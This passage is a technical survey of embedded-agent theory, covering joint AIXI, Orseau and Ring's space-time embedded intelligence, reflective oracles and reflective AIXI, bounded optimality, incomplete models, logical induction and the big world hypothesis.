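Lattimore and colleagues' proof concerns the programs that output the history so far and then break the pattern. Since the rule for the pattern is computable, one can stop each program at its first violation, turning it into a program that outputs a finite string and halts. Flipping the wrong last bit of that string changes its weight by at most a constant factor. But for any infinite sequence, the programs that output exactly its first $n$ bits and halt make up a vanishing share of all the programs that output those bits as $n$ grows. The programs that predict the wrong bit therefore have a vanishing share too.

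Wyeth and Hutter conclude that a normalised joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions it takes, as long as the interaction continues forever. They doubt that the result extends to random environments, but the question is open.

It is also open whether joint AIXI needs the repair. If an action sequence is computable, Solomonoff's theorem covers the entire history, so the sequence can't defeat the unnormalised mixture. For example, if the agent soon settled on always choosing 1, the mixture would learn the echo. But joint AIXI's choices are not computable in general, so this doesn't prove that it avoids the sequences that defeat the mixture.

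A computable version of joint AIXI would produce a computable history in the echo environment, and the full mixture would learn that history. But a computable agent can't use the full mixture. If it used a mixture of short, fast programs instead, it would normally run too slowly to be one of those programs itself, as with the agent based on $\xi^{tl}$.

Wyeth and Hutter think these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs. Meulemans and colleagues have since developed a theory of agents that predict themselves as part of their universe. The theory uses reflective oracles to include the agents in their own hypothesis class.

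### Letting the environment compute the agent

Joint AIXI predicts its actions as part of the world, but a separate machine still computes them. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), remove that machine. They begin with Legg's measure of intelligence, by which AIXI is the best possible agent, and object that an agent built to this standard would compute forever without acting. Under Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, from 1995, the best agent is instead the program that would do best on a given machine. In each cycle the program gets a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second, and if it hasn't finished, the machine takes a default action.

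Orseau and Ring combine the two ideas and allow the program to rewrite itself. It has $\tilde{t}$ steps per cycle and $\tilde{l}$ bits of memory for its code and data, and it outputs both an action and the program for the next cycle. Finding the best agent requires comparing all programs within these limits, but the agent is only one of those programs, so it runs without the overhead of the comparison. AIXItl makes its comparison while it runs, so it needs enough time to run all its policies.

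The next step is to put the agent's code and memory in the environment. A space-embedded agent proposes its next program, but the environment decides what that program will be, so the environment can damage or destroy the agent. An external device still runs the program, with no limit on computation. Orseau and Ring point out that in this setting no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives all other agents 1. The best agent can only be defined as the one that does best on average, given some distribution over environments.

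In the final version, the environment runs the program too. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's memory at step $t$, and let $\rho$ be a distribution that represents what the designers know about the universe. The best space-time-embedded agent is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1:\;\ell(\pi_1)\le\tilde{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

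where $u$ scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. Actions and percepts no longer appear, because the agent's memory is simply a part of the environment that changes over time.

There is no longer a time limit $\tilde{t}$, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. The length limit $\tilde{l}$ remains, but only for the initial program, because without it the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret $\tilde{l}$ as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. From the second step on, the agent can be any size that the environment allows.

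Their example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple local rules. With $\tilde{l} = 10{,}000$, the agent could start as a square of 100 by 100 cells. The pattern in one part of the square is its "heart", and the agent scores 1 for every step in which the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. The agent may have to move, and soon there may be no clear boundary between it and its surroundings.

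This framework can represent both of Soares's games, because Rob's registers and heat are part of the environment. The best initial program for HeatingUp would cooperate and compute very little. It might not contain any hypotheses, so it would not have to be larger than them. Orseau and Ring also avoid the problem of how an agent should reason about its own reasoning, because they select the program with the highest value, whether or not it reasons about itself.

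But in Orseau and Ring's definition, the designers have to select the initial square before the agent starts. There are about $10^{3010}$ possible squares of 100 by 100 cells, and the value of each depends on every future that $\rho$ allows. Orseau and Ring remark that only the programmers exercise genuine choice, and that even the programmers are part of the environment.

Soares objects that the designers must supply $\rho$, which must already contain their beliefs about the world, so the definition gives little guidance on how an agent inside a world should learn what that world is like. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. AIXI's convergence theorem assumes a fixed boundary between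 agent and environment and a hypothesis class that contains the truth. Orseau and Ring's agent need not have either, so no comparable theorem follows about what it will learn.

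## Hypothesis classes that contain their own predictor

Reflective oracles avoid the diagonal argument by answering some queries at random, which allows a hypothesis class to contain its own universal mixture. The programs in these classes have unlimited time. Whether anything similar works for programs with limited time depends on how one counts the computation needed for the oracle's answers.

### An oracle for programs that use the same oracle

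In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers each of a program's queries in a single step. A halting oracle determines whether a given program ever stops. A predictor could use it to skip hypotheses that run forever. But the oracle works only for programs that do not use it, so the predictor would again be outside its own class.

Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that this mismatch recurs for every deterministic oracle. Such an oracle can only approximate, in the limit, the conditional probabilities of the universal mixture over the hypotheses that use it. A stronger oracle can compute them, but it also enlarges the hypothesis class, and it cannot compute the conditional probabilities of the new mixture.

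Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoided this with an oracle that covers programs that query the same oracle and may also toss coins. In the form that Kusum uses, a query consists of a program $T$, a history $x$ and a threshold $p$. (The original version had no history.) The query asks whether $T$, given $x$, outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. Let $\lambda(1 \mid x)$ and $\lambda(0 \mid x)$ be the probabilities that $T$ outputs 1 and 0. The oracle is reflective if every $T$ and $x$ have a completion value $q$ such that

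$$\lambda(1 \mid x) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1 - \lambda(0 \mid x), \qquad O(T,x,p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p < q \\ 0 & \text{if } p > q \end{cases}$$

where $O(T,x,p)$ is the probability that the oracle answers 1. When $p$ equals $q$, the oracle may answer at random, with fresh randomness for each query.

If $T$ always outputs a bit, $q$ is the probability that this bit is 1. If $T$ can run forever, the oracle divides the probability of looping between the two outputs. For example, if $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.1, and otherwise loops, then $q$ can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on how the oracle divides the remaining 0.4. Every program therefore defines a proper probability distribution.

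A program can find $q$ by binary search. It queries the threshold 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow $q$ to an interval of width about 0.001. The search never runs $T$, so it finishes even if $T$ never halts.

### The program that contradicts the oracle

A program can query the oracle about its own output with threshold 1/2 and return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $a$, the program returns 1 with probability $1-a$.

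If $1-a$ were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 1, so $a$ would be 1 and the program would never output 1. If $1-a$ were less than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictions, so $a$ must be 1/2, and the program outputs each bit half the time. With a threshold of 0.7 instead, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.3, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

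A predictor's adversary uses the oracle to find out whether the predictor's probability is above or below one half. If the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random, which makes the adversary's output random too. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that their reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor converges to correct predictions even in this world, where the correct probability is one half, although it still guesses wrong half the time.

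There are many reflective oracles because some queries have several consistent answers. For example, if a program outputs the oracle's answer unchanged, the oracle can always answer 1, always answer 0, or toss a fair coin.

### Why reflective oracles exist

To prove that at least one reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano consider an infinite table that lists a probability of answering 1 for every query and a probability of outputting 1 for every program. Any such table determines a set of corrected tables. A program's corrected value comes from looking one step ahead. If that step is a coin toss or a query, the value is the average over the two states that could follow. A query's corrected value is 1 if the listed probability for the program in the query is above the query's threshold, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. A reflective oracle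 corresponds to a table that is one of its own corrections.

For the program that contradicts the oracle, the correction is 1 if the listed $a$ is below 1/2 and 0 if it is above, so its graph is a step that falls from 1 to 0. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at 1/2, the graph would jump over the line where the correction equals $a$. Random answers fill in the vertical part of the step, which crosses that line at 1/2.

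Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a crossing much more generally. It requires that the permitted corrections of each table form a convex set, and that a limit of permitted corrections is also permitted. Because the table has infinitely many entries, the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem. It shows that a consistent table exists but doesn't provide a way to calculate it.

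### The mixture joins its own class

Fix one reflective oracle and take the class of all programs that can query it, completed so that they always give proper probabilities. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor sample from the mixture over this class by a simple procedure:

1. Draw a program at random according to the prior.
2. Use the oracle to calculate the probability that this program would have produced the history so far.
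3. Accept the program with that probability, and otherwise start again.
4. Output the accepted program's next bit.

If a program gives the history a probability of 1/4, the procedure accepts it one time in four. Accepted programs therefore appear in proportion to their Bayesian weights, and their outputs follow the mixture's prediction. The procedure is itself a program that queries the oracle, so the mixture is in the class.

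This works if the prior weights are computable, but the usual weights, based on the length of the shortest program, can only be approximated from below. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction for such weights. The difficulty is again the division in a conditional probability. The program in this construction has access to its own code and queries the oracle for the probabilities it will have once completed, which it uses as the denominator. The result belongs to the class and dominates every hypothesis in it.

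The class passes the closure test. It contains every computable environment, as well as the mixture over all its members and that mixture's adversary.

### Learning a pattern that covers only part of the data

Closure also makes some things easier to learn. One example is the echo that joint AIXI may fail to learn, but with arbitrary bits in place of the actions. Kusum compares the reflective mixture $\xi^O$ with a hypothesis that predicts every echo with certainty and copies $\xi^O$'s own probabilities for the arbitrary bits. The class contains this hypothesis because it also contains $\xi^O$.

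Suppose the hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, including all constants. By dominance, $\xi^O$ gives every sequence at least $2^{-100}$ times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Both assign the same probabilities to the arbitrary bits, so these probabilities cancel. The product of $\xi^O$'s probabilities for the echoes therefore never falls below $2^{-100}$, so at most 100 of them can be one half or less, whatever the arbitrary bits are. The proof doesn't work for Solomonoff's mixture, whose class need not contain a hypothesis that copies its predictions.

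Kusum extends this to incomplete models, which give only a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on the probability that the next bit is 1. Where the model makes no prediction, the limits are 0 and 1. Let $d_t$ be the distance between $\xi^O$'s probability and the permitted interval at step $t$. For every distribution $\mu$ that respects the limits,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,\big(K(l,u) + C\big)$$

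where $K(l,u)$ is the length of the shortest program for the two limits and $C$ is a constant. If $K(l,u)+C$ is 100, the predictor is expected to miss the interval by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times, however long the sequence. The theorem also covers random patterns, such as a bit that repeats the previous one 90% of the time. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the normalised version of Solomonoff's mixture can learn these, and Kusum's result leaves that question open.

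The reflective predictor is also calibrated on every sequence, provided that calibration is measured with weights that vary gradually with the forecast rather than with sharp categories. For instance, the weights might rise and fall gradually around 0.7. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted frequency of 1s approaches the weighted average forecast. This is compatible with Dawid's argument about miscalibration. On a sequence where a 0 follows every forecast above one half and a 1 follows every other forecast, only finitely many forecasts can be more than, say, 0.01 away from one half, but the sharp category "above one half" may still show a large error.

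Another of Kusum's constructions is a predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in its class. It stores the hypotheses' probabilities in its forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110 and so on. To store 0.8, for example, it forecasts a 1 with probability $(1+0.8)/3 = 0.6$. No sequence begins with more than one of these histories, so storing the probabilities changes at most one forecast per sequence and lowers the sequence's probability by at most a factor of three.

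### Agents that can model their equals

An agent with a reflective oracle can also choose between actions that have exactly the same value, which is one of the obstacles to computing AIXI. Suppose all values are between 0 and 1, and let $V(0)$ and $V(1)$ be the values of two actions. The agent uses a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(1) - V(0) + 1}{2}$$

The agent queries the oracle about this program with threshold 1/2 and takes the action that the oracle returns. If the values of actions 0 and 1 are 0.6 and 0.7, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.55, so the oracle always returns action 1. If the values are equal, the oracle may return either action at random, but both are optimal.

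In matching pennies, two such agents can each treat the other as part of the environment. Suppose the player who wants the coins to differ chose heads more than half the time. The opponent would always choose heads to match, and the first player would then do better by always choosing tails. The only consistent solution is for both to choose heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. For every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle also produces it.

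Reflective AIXI, which Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor defined in 2015, combines this way of choosing actions with the reflective mixture. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. The environment that rewards AIXI only for choosing differently from a copy no longer causes a contradiction, because the agent and the copy query the oracle separately and can make different random choices.

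Game theorists had been looking for such a class since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in infinitely repeated games. They proved that if the players' beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. But the known classes with this property were small, like the class of prisoner's dilemma strategies that loses it when tit-for-tat is added. In 2016, Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a class that contains all computable strategies and the best responses of Bayesian players who believe the others' strategies come from it. Wyeth and colleagues later found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved convergence for Kalai and Lehrer's games, and supplied a proof.

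John Nachbar had proved that no class can meet several natural requirements of this kind at once. One requirement is that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that always picks an action the random one is reasonably likely to take. The reflective class violates this requirement because it contains a strategy that, in round $t$, queries the oracle about what the $t$-th program on a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, so in at least one round it takes an action that the opposing strategy never takes in that round.

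AIXI explores too little, and a hypothesis class that contains its own predictor doesn't fix this. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two reflective agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, and either could win every round by changing its strategy. But if each has a dogmatic prior in favour of its own strategy, neither ever changes. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this problem. Such an agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that, even in an unknown game, the probability that each of these agents plays close to a best response tends to 1.

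Reflective oracles also fill a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI searches for the best action only in the current step and predicts its later actions with a mixture over policies, whereas AIXI plans them. The 2023 results suggest that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI, but they assume that the mixture includes Self-AIXI's own policy. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a policy class that meets this assumption. The convergence results also need a technical condition on how the agent behaves after histories it would not produce, which they do not prove.

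Like joint AIXI, the self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues can treat their own choices as evidence about what another agent with a similar algorithm will do. This lets them cooperate in some ways not open to agents that treat their actions as separate from the world.

### What it takes to compute the oracle

Leike and colleagues showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm numbers all possible queries and builds a table of answers. At level $k$, the table covers the first $k$ queries, with probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. The algorithm runs each queried program for $k$ steps using the table and rejects the table if an output probability already contradicts an answer in it. If the table passes, the algorithm refines it and adds the next query. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries a different table.

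Each level has finitely many tables, so the algorithm returns to each level only finitely often and the answers eventually settle. Level 10 alone has about $10^{30}$ possible tables. One can stop at any time and use the current table, but there is no computable limit on how long the answers take to settle, because such a limit would make the oracle computable. Leike and colleagues prove that the oracle can't be computed, since a program that could calculate the oracle's answer about itself could do the opposite.

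With this oracle, the optimal policies for environments in the class are limit-computable. They are therefore easier to compute than exact AIXI, even though their environments may contain equally powerful agents. They are still impractical. Wyeth and Hutter assess several variants of AIXI as theories of embedded agents and conclude that reflective AIXI remains computationally unbounded. *Embedded Agency* likewise lists the need for unlimited processing power as a major limitation of agents based on reflective oracles.

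A finite set of queries is easier to handle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano considered $n$ queries about programs that each query the oracle at most $B$ times, using only queries from the same set. They turned the search for consistent answers into a game with $n(2B+1)$ players (70 for ten queries with $B = 3$), each with two options. Any Nash equilibrium gives such answers.

The theorem limits the number of queries but not the programs' time or memory, and it doesn't bound the time needed to find the equilibrium. Finding one is hard in general, because the queries can encode games, and consistent answers to them would solve those games. Complexity theorists have shown that finding even approximate equilibria of games is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, and most of them expect that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every problem in that class.

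### Oracles with a time limit

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes a version of reflective oracles for programs with limited time. A program could raise its own limit if each query simply included a number $n$ and the oracle only had to be correct about programs that finish within some polynomial in $n$. Given $n$, the program would run a very long calculation for $n$ steps and, if the calculation hadn't finished, query the oracle about itself with $2^n$ in place of $n$. Writing down $2^n$ takes only about $n$ steps. Starting from 10, the limit would rise to 1,024 and then to about $10^{308}$. To answer correctly, the oracle would need the results of calculations of any length.

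The post solves this by not letting a program use a larger $n$ in its queries than the $n$ it was given. Every chain of queries then stays within the original limit. There are only finitely many queries of that length, so the post argues that consistent answers exist and a computer can find them. A commenter thought the existence proof was not yet rigorous but expected it to work.

If a query counts as one step, two agents with the same time limit can each query such an oracle about the other without exceeding that limit. But a single step can then replace an enormous amount of computation. For example, an agent could use the oracle to factor an RSA public number whose prime factors have 1,024 bits. A program can guess a number of that length at random and output 1 if it divides the public number. If a factor exists, the program outputs 1 with a probability of at least $2^{-1024}$, so a query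 with threshold $2^{-1025}$ determines whether one exists. By fixing one binary digit of the guess at a time, the agent finds a factor after about 1,024 queries.

The post also argues that the oracle covers calculations that need little memory but a very long time. A calculation that uses 100 bits of memory, for example, can go through $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) states. A program runs the calculation for a few steps, then queries the oracle about a program that continues from there in the same way. The same commenter found this proof unclear, and the post gives no upper limit on what the oracle can do.

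The diagonal argument also applies to whatever computes the oracle's answers. Suppose a deterministic program could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities within the oracle's time limit, with a few steps to spare. Another program could then calculate the answer to a query about itself and output the opposite. This second program tosses no coins, so it always outputs the same bit, and a reflective oracle would have to return that bit with certainty. But the program outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction. Computing the oracle deterministically must therefore take longer than running any program it covers, so the size asymmetry now lies with the oracle instead of the agent.

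This argument does not rule out a program that tosses coins to produce answers with the right probabilities. When the time limit is polynomial, however, such a program could also solve the RSA problem and find the secret seed of any pseudorandom generator. If one-way functions exist, no such program can run in polynomial time.

*Towards reflection with relative optimal predictor schemes*, another post on the forum, builds oracles step by step and describes them as bounded analogues of reflective oracles. A randomised algorithm with access to these oracles can solve exponential-time problems. According to the post, this makes them too strong for studying predictors that are uncertain about the results of long calculations.

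Even if each oracle query takes only one step, a time-limited class may not contain its own universal mixture. The sampling procedure for the unlimited mixture keeps drawing programs until one fits the history. If only one 30-bit program fits, that takes about a billion attempts on average, far more than a million-step limit allows. A cleverer use of the oracle might avoid this. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a reflective version of AIXItl as pretty likely to be possible but does not construct one.

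Finding consistent answers takes little computation when few queries depend on one another. Two agents that know each other's programs and play a single round of matching pennies need only two answers, which can be computed with a few lines of arithmetic. Bounded agents can therefore model each other as equals in a small, known game without any special mechanism. But an agent that mixes over all programs of up to 30 bits, including those that query the oracle about one another, may need consistent answers for about two billion programs at once.

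Agents would also have to use the same oracle. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, and different reflective oracles can select different ones. Drivers with different oracles could each be certain of the other's choice and still collide. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle in general, but think it reasonable when an agent predicts itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor point out that the real world contains no reflective oracles, so predictors that model one another will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts.

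## Guarantees for an agent that cannot contain its world

Without a reflective oracle, an agent inside a larger world can't have that world among its hypotheses. It can still have a guarantee, though a weaker one than AIXI's. For example, in any world, Monte Carlo AIXI predicts almost as well as the best suffix tree, but that tree may predict badly. Other proposals compare the agent with the programs its machine could have run instead, or require it to learn only the parts of the world that follow simple rules.

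### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper from 1995, start with a machine instead of a hypothesis class. The machine $M$ has room for only certain programs and executes a limited number of instructions in each time step. Let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the score of program $l$ on this machine, averaged over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ whose probabilities the designer supplies. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

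$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs the machine can run. The environment doesn't wait for the program to finish, so slow calculation lowers the score. A chess program that searches every continuation would eventually find the best move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on time.

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts mail by reading postcodes. Letters arrive at unpredictable moments, and the machine jams if it is still processing the previous letter when the next one arrives. Suppose it has three rules for reading a postcode, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The 7-second rule has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected quality is 0.21. The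 5-second rule has a 50% chance and an expected quality of 0.25, so it is the better program even though it is less accurate. A program can also run a quick rule first and then a slower one. In a simulation with 40 rules and a letter every ten seconds on average, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single rule on the same hardware.

A bounded-optimal agent has no overhead, because the designer compares the programs beforehand, as in Orseau and Ring's framework. That search can be enormous, since a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian solve the problem only for simple machines that run ready-made rules in sequence. They also show that the designer can learn the rules from examples. If each learned rule is within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule with the same running time, and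 each estimate of a rule's quality is within $\varepsilon_q$ of the true value, the resulting program scores at most $\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q$ below the best one.

For harder cases, Russell and Subramanian propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine $k$ times as fast, its worst-case score in every sufficiently complex environment is at least as high as any other program's on the original machine. They construct a program that meets this standard whatever the deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four seconds and so on. If each of these is optimal for its own deadline, a machine four times as fast is enough to match the best program for the actual deadline. They call the combined program universal because it works for any deadline, though the set of environments stays the same.

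Bounded optimality avoids the diagonal argument because it doesn't require the agent to learn every world in $\mathbf{E}$. $\mathbf{E}$ may include a world that runs a copy of the agent and reverses its guesses. The best program does badly in that world but still has the highest average performance, weighted by the designer's probabilities. The guarantee is therefore only as relevant to the actual world as those probabilities are.

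Limits on computation can also change which strategies are in equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited computation always defect. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that players can mostly cooperate in equilibrium if the number of memory states each has is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

### A rule inside a process the agent cannot compute

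In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) keeps the hypothesis class but lets each hypothesis describe only part of the world. She considers it unrealistic to assume that the environment is simpler than its observer. But a very complex environment may have some simple features that a forecaster can aim to capture.

An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything that might happen, whereas an incomplete model is a set of such distributions that agree on some feature and may differ on everything else. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

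Suppose that in each round the forecaster sees a 20-bit number and then a label, which is 1 if the number is divisible by 3 and 0 otherwise. The numbers come from a process that the forecaster can't compute. A complete hypothesis about this world would need the right probability for every number, and the forecaster has no such hypothesis. But it can have an incomplete model that contains every distribution in which the labels follow the rule. This set includes the true distribution, whatever process generates the numbers.

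Kosoy's theorem shows that, for any countable class of incomplete models, some forecaster's predictions converge with probability one to every model in the class that the true distribution satisfies. In the example, the forecaster comes to expect the correct label for whatever number appears, and becomes confident that the rule will still hold any fixed number of rounds ahead. Standard guarantees for worlds outside the hypothesis class usually cover only short-term forecasts.

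The proof treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market. Each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets are profitable if the model is true, and the forecaster sets its probabilities so that all the gamblers together make no profit. In the example, one gambler bets on the correct label and never on the numbers. If the forecaster gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, a ticket that pays $1 costs 80 cents, and a gambler who stakes everything multiplies its money by 1.25.

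Suppose that, in a simplified version of the market, this gambler starts with a thousandth of all the money and the total never grows. Its money can then grow at most a thousandfold. Since $1.25^{31}$ is more than 1,000, the forecaster can give the correct label a probability of 0.8 or less in at most 30 rounds. The argument is similar to the one for dominance, but it doesn't require predicting the numbers. Kusum proved a related result for reflective oracles that limits the total error.

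The world's numbers may depend on the forecasts. Even if the world ran a copy of the forecaster and always showed a number to which the copy assigned a low probability, the forecaster would still learn the labels. The necessary probabilities exist by a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies because the gamblers' stakes change gradually with the forecast. Kakutani's theorem is also used for reflective oracles.

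The size asymmetry still applies to the rules for the labels, but no longer to the whole world. A computable forecaster must leave out some computable rules, such as the one that reverses its own guesses, but the process that produces the numbers can be arbitrarily complex. Using a universal class of rules would make the forecaster uncomputable. Kosoy doesn't analyse the forecaster's running time, and her theorem gives no rate of convergence.

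When only the next observation matters, this example belongs to a setting in machine learning called "sleeping experts", in which each expert predicts only in some rounds. Kosoy's models can express more. For a sensor with three possible readings, a model might specify only that each reading always has a probability of at least 0.1. Such a model covers every process seen through a sensor that gives a random reading 30% of the time.

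Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy later developed with Alexander Appel, extends this approach to agents that act. Such an agent assesses a policy by its expected reward in the worst case the incomplete model allows. Suppose it can either predict a label for a reward of 1 or predict the next number for a reward of 100. The model allows a world that never shows the predicted number, so the second option is worth nothing in the worst case and the agent predicts the label. If the world satisfies the model, the agent can expect at least the worst-case reward, even though it can't predict most of what will happen. However, it may pass up larger rewards in worlds that are better than the worst case, unless it has another model that describes them.

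### Probabilities for calculations that take too long

A Bayesian learner can't use a hypothesis until it has calculated what the hypothesis predicts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a betting market that assigns probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations. Kosoy adapted her betting market from this one.

A logical inductor assigns prices to sentences of mathematics, such as "this program outputs 0", and revises them every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Traders buy and sell shares at the current prices while a slow process proves theorems one by one. On day $n$, each trader may run for at most a polynomial number of steps in $n$.

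A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. These gains and losses are calculated for every combination of values that unproven sentences' shares could have, given the theorems proved so far. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" always cost 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day. It would risk a limited amount before the sentence was proved, then gain 50 cents a day forever. The prices form a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit them.

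Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can calculate such prices. Their algorithm has two parts:

1. A trading firm combines the first $n$ traders on day $n$. It includes several copies of each trader, with different limits on how much the copy may lose. The copy of trader $k$ that may lose at most $b$ dollars gets a weight of $2^{-k-b}$.
2. A market maker looks for prices at which the firm's trades on day $n$ can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

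The firm can therefore never gain more than $1 in total. If one trader could exploit the market, its fixed share of the firm would bring in unlimited profits, while all the others together could lose the firm at most $2. That would contradict the limit of $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

A logical inductor can make useful forecasts about calculations that take much longer than its own. If a polynomial-time method generates programs that all halt, the inductor learns to assign each a probability near 1 of halting, often long before it could run them. If no fast method can predict the distant digits of π, it learns to give each possible value of a distant digit a probability of about 10%. A logical inductor could therefore at least assign calibrated probabilities to the results of long calculations that AIXItl's policies would have to treat as unknown.

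A logical inductor can also have beliefs about itself without running itself. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns what its current prices are and comes to trust its future prices more than its current ones.

The inductor needs more computing time than the traders it prevents from exploiting its prices. To set its prices on day $n$, it runs the first $n$ traders, including some with very large polynomial limits on their running time. It then searches possible price lists by brute force. If the trades involve 50 sentences, it may have to check each list against $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, combinations of true and false.

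A faster algorithm could not remove the asymmetry entirely. Let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 50 cents". If a program could calculate the prices in polynomial time, a trader could use it to find the price of $\chi_n$. The trader could buy a share if the price is below 50 cents, which makes the sentence true, and sell one otherwise. It would gain at least 50 cents per trade, and it could keep its possible losses small by waiting for a proof before each new trade. This trader would exploit the market, so no polynomial-time program can calculate a logical inductor's prices.

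Ordinary traders can't use this trick because they have to adjust their orders gradually as the price changes. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells above must trade almost nothing when the price is very close to 50 cents, so the market maker can set the price there.

Garrabrant and colleagues note that stricter limits on the traders, such as $n^2$ steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. The asymmetry would then hold at a lower level of computation, as it does when one lowers the time limit in the mixture $\xi^{tl}$.

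Logical induction keeps a form of universality because, in the limit, its prices dominate Solomonoff's mixture. An inductor that treats its observations as new axioms would therefore eventually predict them at least as well as the mixture does, up to a constant. But Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the known bounds on how long this takes are poor and that the algorithm is impractical. The algorithm also doesn't choose actions or decide which calculations are worth doing.

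### A finite agent in a universal world

*The World Is Bigger!*, a 2025 paper by Alex Lewandowski and colleagues, defines the environment so that it is bigger than the agent. This definition is a version of what Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is bigger than any agent in it. On this view, an agent should keep adapting because it lacks the capacity to learn a solution that works forever.

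Lewandowski and colleagues study universal-local environments, which can simulate any program and follow the same local rule everywhere. In the Game of Life, for example, each cell's next state depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours, but predicting further ahead requires knowing the states of a larger region. After ten steps, a cell's state can depend on any of the 441 cells in the surrounding square.

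The agent is a finite region of this environment. It has an internal state, takes input from part of its surroundings and produces output, and the environment's own rule carries out each of its steps. The paper proves that the agent's internal state limits its capacity, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce. An agent with ten bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. If a light flashes every 2,000 steps and nothing else changes, the agent can't predict the flashes, because it runs out of states before counting to 2,000. An 11-bit counter is enough to control the light.

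The agent is also slower than its world, because one of its steps may take many environment steps. But the theorem doesn't imply that every such agent will find its surroundings unpredictable. In the Game of Life, an agent surrounded by permanently empty cells would have very little to predict.

Instead of reward, Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective called interactivity:

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{\text{future}}) - K(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}})$$

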